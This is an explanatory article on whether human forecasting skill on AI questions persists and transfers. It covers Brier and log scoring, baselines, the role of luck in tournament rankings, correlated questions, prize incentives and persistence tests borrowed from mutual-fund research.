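# Does forecasting skill on AI questions last over time and carry over between kinds of question?

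## How forecasters are scored and what a track record is

Governments, AI companies and charitable funders have to plan without knowing, for example, when AI systems will reach a given ability or whether those systems will cause a catastrophe. One source of guidance is judgmental forecasting, in which people study a question and assign a probability to each possible answer. Researchers collect these forecasts in contests and surveys and score them once the outcomes are known, which gives each participant a track record.

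AI experts and forecasters with strong records on other subjects give very different estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3% and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, moved neither side by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reported a wider gap, 20% against 0.12%, for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, but that project brought together 22 people who already disagreed. Experts and forecasters were closer on less extreme harms.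 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record 70%, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

A minister deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst outcomes still has to choose whose forecast to use. An obvious choice is whoever has forecast best so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this as one potential path, which is to find out who is accurate over the short run and rely on those people for the long run. To judge that approach, we need to know what goes into a track record, starting with how forecasts are scored.

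### From a forecast to a score

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a stated outcome will happen by a stated date, such as 0.8, or 80%, for "this company will release a new model before 1 July". The question resolves when the outcome is known and the organisers can score the forecasts, which can take a long time. Only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, some of which were about the year 2100, had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

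Organisers have to fix the resolution criteria in advance. If they have not settled whether a limited preview counts as a release, a forecaster who said 90% and another who said 10% can both claim to have been right. Murphy and colleagues see this problem in many earlier surveys of AI experts. Even with careful wording, they had to drop one of their own questions, about AI use during school teaching hours, because respondents had misread it.

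The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 article in *Monthly Weather Review*. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to the model release scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company releases the model and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The organisers average these scores over all the questions a person answered, and a lower average is better. Published scores follow several conventions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, double the score, so it runs from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front, so higher is better.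 All the Brier scores given here run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If the true probability of the event is q, the average score that a forecast of p will earn works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and a worse score of 0.1825 if they exaggerate to 95%. Statisticians call a score proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the survey that Murphy and colleagues run, ties part of its respondents' pay to a proper score for this reason. Forecasters lose this incentive to report what they believe when only first place earns a prize. As MacKay points out, a contestant in second place with a few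 questions left does better to give more extreme probabilities than they believe and hope to be lucky, so the top-ranked forecaster may have gambled to get there.

The main alternative is the log score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. The 80% forecast of the model release scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the release happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Going from 80% to 99% on an event that doesn't happen raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98, but the log score from 1.61 to 4.61. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong gets an infinite log score, which no later success can offset.

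The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently when a question has more than two possible outcomes. MacKay imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster has the better log score, having put more on the right result, but the Brier score favours the first (0.19 against 0.20) because it also depends on how each forecaster spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes. This disagreement does not arise on yes-or-no questions, which is one reason the Brier score has stayed popular.

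### Why a score needs a baseline

A reader can learn almost nothing from an average Brier score of 0.15 without knowing what the questions were. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability q of every event has an expected score of q(1 − q), the term above. That is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so two such forecasters, one answering only questions of the first kind and the other only questions of the second, would have expected scores that differ by a factor of about five.

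Forecasters who choose which questions to answer can exploit this, on purpose or not. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, to protect an average score of p(1 − p), a forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, they should skip anything between 20% and 80%, where most of the interesting disagreements are.

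The remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline, which is another forecast on the same questions. The crudest baseline gives every option the same probability and so scores 0.25 on each yes-or-no question; *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) calls this an uninformed judge. Predicting that nothing will change, or that the present trend will continue, is harder to beat, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the XPT with both. Another baseline is the median forecast of everyone else in the contest.

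A forecaster's edge is how much better they score than the baseline on the same questions. It is similar to what fund researchers call alpha, the return a manager earns beyond a market benchmark. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.20 on a hard set of questions where the crowd median scores 0.24, and another averages 0.05 on an easy set where the crowd median scores 0.04. The first forecaster's edge is +0.04 and the second's is −0.01, even though the second's raw score looks four times as good. The second would have scored better by copying the crowd median.

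A forecaster's edge is always relative to a particular baseline. If a forecaster scores 0.18, where lower is better, on questions where an uninformed judge scores 0.25, the no-change rule 0.17 and the crowd median 0.16, the forecaster has beaten only the first of these three baselines. Saying only that someone "beat the baseline" can therefore leave out a lot.

Researchers compare forecasters with one another in slightly different ways. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* describes a standardised score, which subtracts the average score of all participants on a question from the forecaster's score and divides the result by the spread of participants' scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the same adjustment because the people in its data could pick their own questions. Timing also matters, since a forecast made the day before a deadline rests on more news than one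 made months earlier. For people who start forecasting on a question late, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* fills in the group's median score for each day before their first forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people, so that it is measured against what others had just predicted.

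When people or programs have answered different questions, analysts sometimes estimate how hard each question was and correct for it, though the correction is only as accurate as those estimates. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems with about 500 questions in each fortnightly round, subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on it, then adds back the average difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), this adjusted Brier score was the leaderboard's official measure until March 2026, when an index equal to 100 × (1 − the square root of the average adjusted score) replaced it. Higher index values are better, and an average adjusted score of 0.25 becomes 50, while one of 0.09 becomes 70.

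None of these methods makes scores from separate contests fully comparable. Dividing by the baseline makes the same improvement count for more where the baseline is lower. An improvement of 0.01 is 4% of the baseline score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 11% of the baseline of 0.09 in a town where it rains one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events had different frequencies.

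Within a single contest, too, some questions count far more than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half of them rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses has an average score of about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who lowers their average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 wins with an overall average of about 0.10, since lower scores are better.

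The dispute about AI risk is over small probabilities, which the Brier score barely distinguishes when the event does not happen. If a disaster does not happen, forecasts of 3% and 0.4% get Brier scores less than 0.001 apart. Forecasts of 50% and 55% for an ordinary event that does happen get scores almost 0.05 apart, a difference more than fifty times as large. A good average Brier score is therefore mostly evidence of how well a person forecasts events with middling probabilities.

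### Tournaments, panels, superforecasters and domain experts

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers rank them by accuracy after the questions resolve. The best-known was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, run by the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams competed over four years on some 500 questions about world events. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that one team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited more than 3,000 volunteers to give probabilities on precisely defined questions.

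An expert panel is a repeated survey of the same people. LEAP has surveyed AI experts, accurate forecasters and members of the public every month since June 2025. Its organisers also use it to track individuals over time. In the spring of 2026 they repeated a question from the first round, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 people gave about nine months apart. A panel can score its members as a tournament does once enough of its questions have resolved, but until then it only records their opinions.

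In the Good Judgment Project, a "superforecaster" was someone in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the project used a single measure, a forecaster's rank at the end of a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Good Judgment Inc., the company that keeps the list today, also adds people who have done very well on its public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues note that most superforecasters qualified through the original project. Both groups earned the title with past scores, largely on geopolitical questions.

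A person can be classed as a domain expert without having made any forecasts. For the XPT, two analysts independently sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. LEAP looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that one can find experts by reading résumés, but finding skilled forecasters requires a setting that tracks accuracy. The same person can be both, but an expert's forecasting skill has to be measured.

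### Four claims in one record

An invented forecaster, Dana, answered 60 questions about AI benchmarks in 2024 and finished with the largest edge among 200 entrants. People who cite such a record tend to conflate four claims about it.

Anyone with the resolved questions, the forecasts and a stated baseline can check that Dana did well, and Dana's later forecasts won't change that.

Skill is one possible explanation for Dana's score. It would mean that Dana's probabilities were closer to the truth than other people's, and that the result was not due to luck. The ranking alone cannot establish this, because someone has to come first among 200 entrants even if all of them are equally good. Atanasov and Himmelstein define skill as a tendency towards consistently strong performance relative to others, and they call for many questions to reduce the effect of luck.

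To say that Dana's skill lasts is to make a claim about persistence, the degree to which forecasters who are ahead in one period are also ahead in the next, on new questions. Even if Dana is skilled, the lead may not last, because the subject may change, Dana may lose interest, or competitors may catch up. MacKay won his mathematics department's first football forecasting contest in 2010 with back-of-the-envelope estimates, but did much worse once his colleagues began to use data from the football federations, which could have happened even if his method was as good as before.

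Whether Dana's skill extends to other kinds of question depends on transfer, the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores draws on knowledge of how laboratories build and test models. Estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction within 75 years also depends on judgments about war, politics and how systems that do not exist yet will behave, and the event has no precedent. Dana might be reliably excellent at forecasting benchmark scores and no better than average at estimating extinction risk.

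A minister choosing between 3% and 0.38% as the probability of extinction by 2100 needs to know whether forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. The title "superforecaster" means that someone forecast well, usually on questions about world events that resolved within months. Any broader claim about their skill needs further evidence. An expert's publications show knowledge of AI, but not whether the expert can turn that knowledge into accurate probabilities. The direct test is to score the same people on both kinds of question, but forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone decide.

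## How much of one tournament's ranking is luck

Dana, the invented forecaster who finished with the largest edge among 200 entrants, could have been skilled, lucky or both. Because the Brier score is simple, we can calculate how large a lead luck alone can produce.

### Two forecasters and a coin toss

The expected score given earlier, for a forecast p and a true probability q, comes from weighting the two possible scores, (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, by their chances:

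q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters' expected scores on the same question differ only in (p − q)², the squared error of their probability, so the penalty for a moderate error is very small. An error of 10 percentage points adds a penalty of 0.01 per question, and an error of 5 points adds 0.0025.

Now take two forecasters, who give probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the outcome is o (1 or 0), the second forecaster's score is higher, and so worse, by

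D = (p₂ − o)² − (p₁ − o)² = (p₂ − p₁)(p₁ + p₂ − 2o)

The average of D is (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)², the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors. The standard deviation of D is 2√(q(1 − q)) times the gap between the forecasts. When the errors are small, the standard deviation is much larger than the average, because the average depends on the squared errors and the standard deviation depends on the gap itself.

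MacKay works through a case where the true probability is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while one who says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. On each question, the worse forecaster is equally likely to finish 0.09 ahead or 0.11 behind. The better forecaster's edge averages 0.01 a question, and its standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large.

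Luck averages out slowly as the number of questions grows. Over N independent questions, the better forecaster's expected edge stays at 0.01, while the spread of the average difference shrinks to 0.1/√N. After 100 questions the spread is 0.01, the same size as the edge, and the worse forecaster still finishes ahead about 16% of the time. After 400 questions that chance is about 2%. If the worse forecaster were off by 5 points instead of 10, it would take 400 questions to reach 16% and 1,600 to reach 2%. More predictable events need fewer questions. Where the true probability is 90%, the spread for someone off by 10 points is 0.06 per question, and about 36 questions bring the chance down to 16%.

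Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real contest, but 2√(q(1 − q)) is never more than 1. The spread of the average difference is therefore at most the typical gap between the two people's forecasts divided by √N. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, MacKay would want a lead of more than 0.02 over 100 questions before ruling out luck. He won the 2010 football contest by far less than that, finishing 0.002 ahead of his head of department over 64 matches. His head of department had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that he was probably lucky, and that the scores determined the leading contestants' ranks only to within three to five places.

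### The winner of a large field

The more entrants a contest has, the more likely it is that someone will score well by luck. Suppose all 200 people in Dana's contest were equally skilled, and each forecast either 40% or 60% at random on 60 questions whose true probability was 50%. Each person's expected edge over a baseline of 50% on every question would be −0.01. The luckiest of the 200 would be on the right side of 50% on about 40 questions and finish with an average score of about 0.227, an edge of +0.023.

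*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) used simulation to test whether the most able entrants finish at the top. The simulated tournament has 100 questions, ten each with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed error, and on every question gives the true probability plus or minus that error, with the direction chosen at random. As expected, the better forecaster usually wins one-on-one comparisons. A perfect forecaster beats one with a 10-point error 87% of the time, and a forecaster with a 10-point error beats one with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

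Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

The best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities, so their forecasts are nearly the same and so are their scores. However many of them enter, their chance of producing an exceptional score is about the same as if only one had entered. Contestants with moderate errors all give different forecasts. Each can expect a slightly worse score than the best forecasters, but among a hundred of them, a few will have erred mostly towards what actually happened.

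For example, if every true probability is 50% and we add up the scores over 100 questions instead of averaging them, the perfect forecaster gets exactly 25 points, where lower is better. Someone off by 10 percentage points on each question expects a score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone off by 20 percentage points expects 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. In a large field, the luckiest contestants can finish three standard deviations better than expected, which would be a score of about 23 for either of these people. Aldous therefore expects a winning score of around 23, from a contestant who might be only the 100th or 200th best forecaster.

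Aldous compares this to archers who aim at red targets while the judges measure the distance to invisible blue targets, each placed at random near a red one. The skilled archers all hit close to the red targets and get similar scores. Among the many poorer archers, a few happen to miss in the direction of the blue targets.

In this example the winner beats the perfect forecaster by 0.02 a question. MacKay treats the same lead as good evidence when comparing two people, but that test is for a pair chosen in advance, while a tournament winner is whoever gets the best score out of hundreds. Metaculus, a website that runs public forecasting contests, explains the difference with coins. Five heads in a row would be some evidence that a particular coin is biased, but if you toss 100 fair coins five times each, about three will come up heads every time.

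How far this applies to real tournaments depends on how accurate the best forecasters are. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with typical errors of 15 to 45 points, better contestants won more often than worse ones, but the winner was still less likely to be one of the very best than intuition suggests. Aldous concludes that a win is strong evidence of ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. They probably aren't reliably close on questions about AI, so the extreme result, in which the best never win, may not apply there.

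The simulation also assumes that errors are independent across contestants and across questions, which Aldous considers its more serious weakness. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a real field of 300 varies less than the simulated one. But luck matters more when errors and outcomes are linked across questions, and this problem is especially bad for AI questions.

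### Why forty AI questions can count as five

The √N in MacKay's calculation assumes that each question is a fresh test. Suppose instead that the score difference D between two forecasters has correlation r between any two questions. If D has spread s on each question, the variance of its average (the square of its spread) is

(s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

Independent questions would give s²/N, so N related questions are worth only as much as

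N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of questions. With N = 40 and r = 0.2 it is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5. Dana's 60 questions would count as 4.7.

In MacKay's example, a forecaster who is off by 10 points would beat a perfect one about 26% of the time over 40 independent questions. If the correlation between questions is 0.2, this would happen about 42% of the time, and increasing the number of questions to 400 lowers that only to about 41%.

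D is correlated between two questions only if the outcomes tend to go together and the two forecasters disagree in the same direction on both. If Dana expects faster progress than a rival on one benchmark and slower progress on another, a general acceleration helps Dana's score on the first question and hurts it on the second. But many people expect AI in general to move fast or slowly, and that expectation affects all their AI forecasts. When two such people compete on 40 benchmark questions, they are largely repeating the same disagreement on each one.

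There is good evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations scored on all of them. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, every pair was positively correlated, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. A model's release date predicted about half of the variation in the main underlying factor. After Zhu controlled for release date, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell only from about 75% to 60%, so a model that scores higher on one benchmark than its release date predicts tends to do so on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, although some models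 are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

These correlations are not estimates of r, because they compare models with one another and include the part of the trend that forecasters can anticipate, whereas r depends on how strongly the surprises are correlated. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. More direct evidence comes from a tournament on AI progress that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. The crowd did not consistently overestimate or underestimate progress overall, but it underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A forecaster who generally expected fast progress would have gained on the benchmark questions and lost on the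 others, so the organisers' choice of questions would have helped determine who looked skilled. With so few categories, the crowd's errors in each direction may have been partly due to chance.

Metaculus now tries to correct for related questions by giving them less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three such questions together count as 1.5. For 40 questions, the formula gives a total of 5.2, close to the 4.5 above. Metaculus admits there is no fully objective way to set the weights for questions that are similar but not logically linked.

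The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. When Metaculus reweighted a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, one program rose from 13th place to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. In the following quarter, Metaculus compared the best program with ten professional forecasters on questions with a total weight of 96. The professionals did better, but a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time between two equally good sides. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a spring 2026 survey of program builders, correlates programs' features with their scores. It includes only programs with at least 100 scored questions in these correlations, so that a few lucky forecasts cannot swing the results. That minimum is sensible, but as MacKay's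 example shows, luck can still affect scores considerably over 100 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had 38 resolved questions from the XPT, and only some of those were about AI.

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, and these can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Rankings made while a contest is still running therefore favour forecasters who give higher probabilities. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about the next ten years, each with a 20% chance of a yes, spread evenly over the decade. After one year about two have resolved, both as yes. On those two, a forecaster who said 50% to everything scores 0.25 and one who correctly said 20% scores 0.64, where lower is better. The better forecaster moves ahead only at the end of the decade, when the remaining questions resolve as no, with an expected average of 0.16 against 0.25.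 To avoid this problem, Metaculus left questions out of its analysis until their scheduled date, even if the answer was already known.

### Prizes for the top few

So far we have assumed that all contestants report what they believe. As noted earlier, a prize for coming first gives them reasons to report something else, which makes the ranking even harder to interpret.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one question and two contestants, who believe the chance of an event is 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first contestant wins if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on US college basketball run by the data science site Kaggle, used this strategy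 systematically. He modelled the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts when a tournament has more questions. In a simulation in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, a perfect forecaster faces 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. Honest forecasts put this person in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of them raises that to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting any one forecast helps much less. But related questions act like a smaller number of independent ones, so a contest with 40 AI questions may be closer to the five-question case than it looks. A contestant who wants to win it might improve their chances by picking a scenario, either very fast or very slow progress, and exaggerating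 every forecast in that direction.

The leader can gain from the opposite kind of dishonesty, which is to report less extreme probabilities than they believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, consider a contestant who knows the true probabilities while everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. If the true probability is 90% on every question, the informed contestant has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%, for any number of questions from 32 up. The moderate forecasts have a worse expected score, but the score varies less, which protects the lead. In 2010 MacKay, ahead with a few games to go, similarly submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and found that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds his closest rival was using. However,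 Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay close to their true beliefs if each thinks they can win and neither knows much about what the other will report.

A score from a winner-take-all contest can therefore make a gambler look better than they are and a cautious leader look worse. Some organisers have responded by fixing the time of the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranks everyone on the forecasts they had in place on 17 January, so nobody can see the standings and then gamble or play safe. Contestants can still exaggerate from the start, as in the example with 80% and 90%. MacKay's department instead switched to the log score after 2014, but some players still put 100% on one outcome near the end and finished with an infinitely bad score.

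Metaculus spreads the money more widely. In 2024, Sylvain announced in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that each contestant's share would be proportional to the square of their total score, measured relative to the other contestants, with negative totals earning nothing. In some earlier tournaments, one person took more than 90% of the pool. Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that making shares proportional to the score itself would have given everyone very little, and that the squared rule, applied to past tournaments, would have given the top forecaster 21% on average and the top ten 73%.

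Squaring the points still leaves some contestants with an incentive to gamble. In Sylvain's worked example with a $1,000 pool, the contestants with positive totals have 1,200, 600 and 300 points, and the one with 600 gets $190. If that person could swap the 600 points for an even chance of 200 or 1,000, and the others' totals stayed the same, the expected prize would rise to about $210. A similar gamble would lower the leader's expected prize. The leader therefore still has a reason to be cautious and the runner-up a reason to take risks, though both incentives are weaker than with a single prize.

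Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no randomness, can guarantee that honesty is always strictly best. They propose holding a lottery on each question, in which a contestant's chance of winning rises with their score relative to the average of the others, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, honest forecasts then give each contestant the best chance of winning the prize. But the lotteries add luck to a process that already has too much of it. According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters grows as n log n with such lotteries, compared with log n in an ordinary contest with honest entrants. They know of no significant contest that has used such lotteries.

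Srinivasan and colleagues propose a scoring method to reduce the role of luck. It compares each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, typically the top 5%, instead of with the outcome. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score, but scores well under the new method if the top contestants averaged 4%. The researchers tested the method on a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, and on 58 questions from a US government forecasting programme. They repeatedly scored people on a random subset of the questions and checked how well those scores predicted accuracy against the outcomes of ten others. In both datasets, the new scores predicted that accuracy better than ordinary scores from the same number of questions.

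The method assumes that contestants' errors are independent given the true probability, which is doubtful for AI questions. If progress has been fast, the top 5% will include many people who expected fast progress, and scoring everyone against their average rewards sharing that expectation. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest treating each cluster of related questions separately, but a contest about AI benchmarks may be a single cluster. Their test questions also came from the same contest as the questions used for scoring, so we can't tell from the results whether the same people would be ahead in a later period. Finding that out would require tests over several periods.

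## How fund researchers separate luck from skill, and the same tests for forecasters

People who choose an investment fund face much the same problem as the minister. Thousands of managers pick shares, some beat the market by a wide margin, and investors have to guess which ones will do it again. Economists have studied the question since at least 1933, when Alfred Cowles published "Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?" They usually measure success by alpha, the counterpart of a forecaster's edge, and most of their tests need only small changes to work on forecasters.

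### Following last year's winners

The simplest test ranks everyone by their results in one period and follows the top and bottom groups into the next. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, applied it to 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993. At the start of each year, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return, tracked each group for a year, and then sorted again.

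In the year used for sorting, the top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth by 24 percentage points. The following year the gap between the same groups was still about 8 points, but Carhart could explain most of it by factors other than lasting skill. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, an effect called momentum, and the top funds happened to own a lot of them. Momentum and two other market-wide patterns accounted for 4.6 of the 8 points, fees for 0.7 and trading costs for 1. Most of the remainder came from the bottom tenth, which did worse than its costs would explain. Between the top tenth and the second-worst tenth, only 0.1 points of a 5.4-point gap remained unexplained.

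The winners' lead was also short-lived. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth were no longer there a year later, and after that year the groups' returns did not differ measurably, except that the worst funds continued to perform poorly. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for 1963–1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, even over one year.

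Investors are often more impressed by a run of good years than by one. But if 400 entrants have no skill, and each has a one-in-four chance of finishing in the top quarter every season, then

400 × (1/4)³ = 6.25

so about six of them will finish there three seasons running. A count of consistent winners means little until we compare it with this number.

The index company S&P Dow Jones Indices makes that comparison regularly, most recently in May 2026. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that 0.46% of the US share funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, compared with the (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%, expected by chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that among funds that invest in large companies, 4.5% of those that began in the top half stayed there throughout,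 fewer than the 6.25% expected by chance. The company takes this as evidence that success tends to come from luck.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers allow, because even a skilled manager is unlikely to have an unbroken run. Someone with a 35% chance of reaching the top quarter each year, compared with 25% for an average manager, has only a 1.5% chance of doing so four more years in a row. A few such managers among hundreds of average ones would hardly change the total. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) makes a related criticism of Carhart's kind of test. If one year's results are mostly noise, the winners are mostly lucky, and their ordinary results the next year are weak evidence about the few skilled managers among them.

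To run Carhart's test on forecasters, we would sort them by their edge in one season and compare the groups' average edge on new questions in the next. Comparing groups rather than individuals averages out much of the individual luck. We would also need to look for a counterpart to momentum. The obvious candidate for AI questions is a general outlook that happened to suit both seasons.

### How far a winner should fall back

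Most winners will do worse next time even if their skill has not changed, because people who come first have usually had good luck as well. How far they should fall depends on reliability, the share of the differences between scores that comes from stable skill:

expected next score = average + reliability × (present score − average)

The formula assumes that both periods have the same average, the same spread of skill and the same amount of luck. Suppose Dana's edge was +0.03 in a contest where the average entrant's was −0.005. With a reliability of 0.3, we should expect Dana's next edge to be −0.005 + 0.3 × 0.035, or about +0.006. Regression to the mean would therefore explain a fall from +0.03 to +0.006 without any loss of ability.

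Reliability can be very low in fund management. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes the finance scholar Bradford Cornell's study of 1,034 funds that all held similar shares. About 92% of the differences in their performance were random noise, which implies a reliability of about 0.08. With that reliability, we would expect Dana's next edge to be about −0.002, slightly worse than the baseline.

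One way to estimate reliability is to score people on two separate sets of questions and correlate the scores. If skill is stable and the luck in the two sets is independent, the correlation equals the reliability. A correlation of 0.3 between two seasons could therefore mean that skill did not change but each season measured it poorly. The estimate is too high if anything besides skill links the two sets of scores. If someone splits one year's AI questions in half, for example, the same surprises will have helped the same people in both halves.

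Poor measurement also hides links between different abilities. If researchers correlate scores on AI benchmark questions with scores on questions about wars and elections, they should expect to see

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If the two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.32, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.4. Multiplying a true correlation of 0.75 between the two skills by 0.4 gives a correlation of only 0.30 between the scores, from which a reader could easily conclude that skill hardly transfers.

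Researchers can reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. The estimate is accurate only if the reliabilities are. If researchers wrongly put both reliabilities at 0.25, they would divide an observed correlation of 0.30 by 0.25 and get 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. A few dozen resolved questions are too few to estimate the reliabilities well enough to rely much on this correction.

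### Comparing the results with a world without skill

Researchers can also test for skill without waiting for a second period, by checking whether results are more spread out than luck would make them. The economist Cochrane explains in notes on Fama and French's work that if a fund's returns vary over time with a standard deviation of σ, luck alone will make the funds' averages over T periods differ with a standard deviation of σ/√T. Any spread beyond that must come from real differences between the funds.

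In MacKay's example, luck gave the average edge over 100 questions a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose the same is true for everyone in a contest, and the averages across contestants have a standard deviation of 0.015. The total variance is then 0.015², or 0.000225. Luck accounts for 0.01², or 0.0001, which is 44% of the total. The remaining 56% is the reliability.

But the 56% reliability figure assumes that the questions are independent. If each person's luck has a correlation of 0.01 between any two questions, then under the formula for related questions given earlier, the variance due to luck nearly doubles, to 0.000199. Reliability then falls to 12%. An organiser could hardly detect a correlation that small in 100 questions, and the true correlation for AI questions may well be larger.

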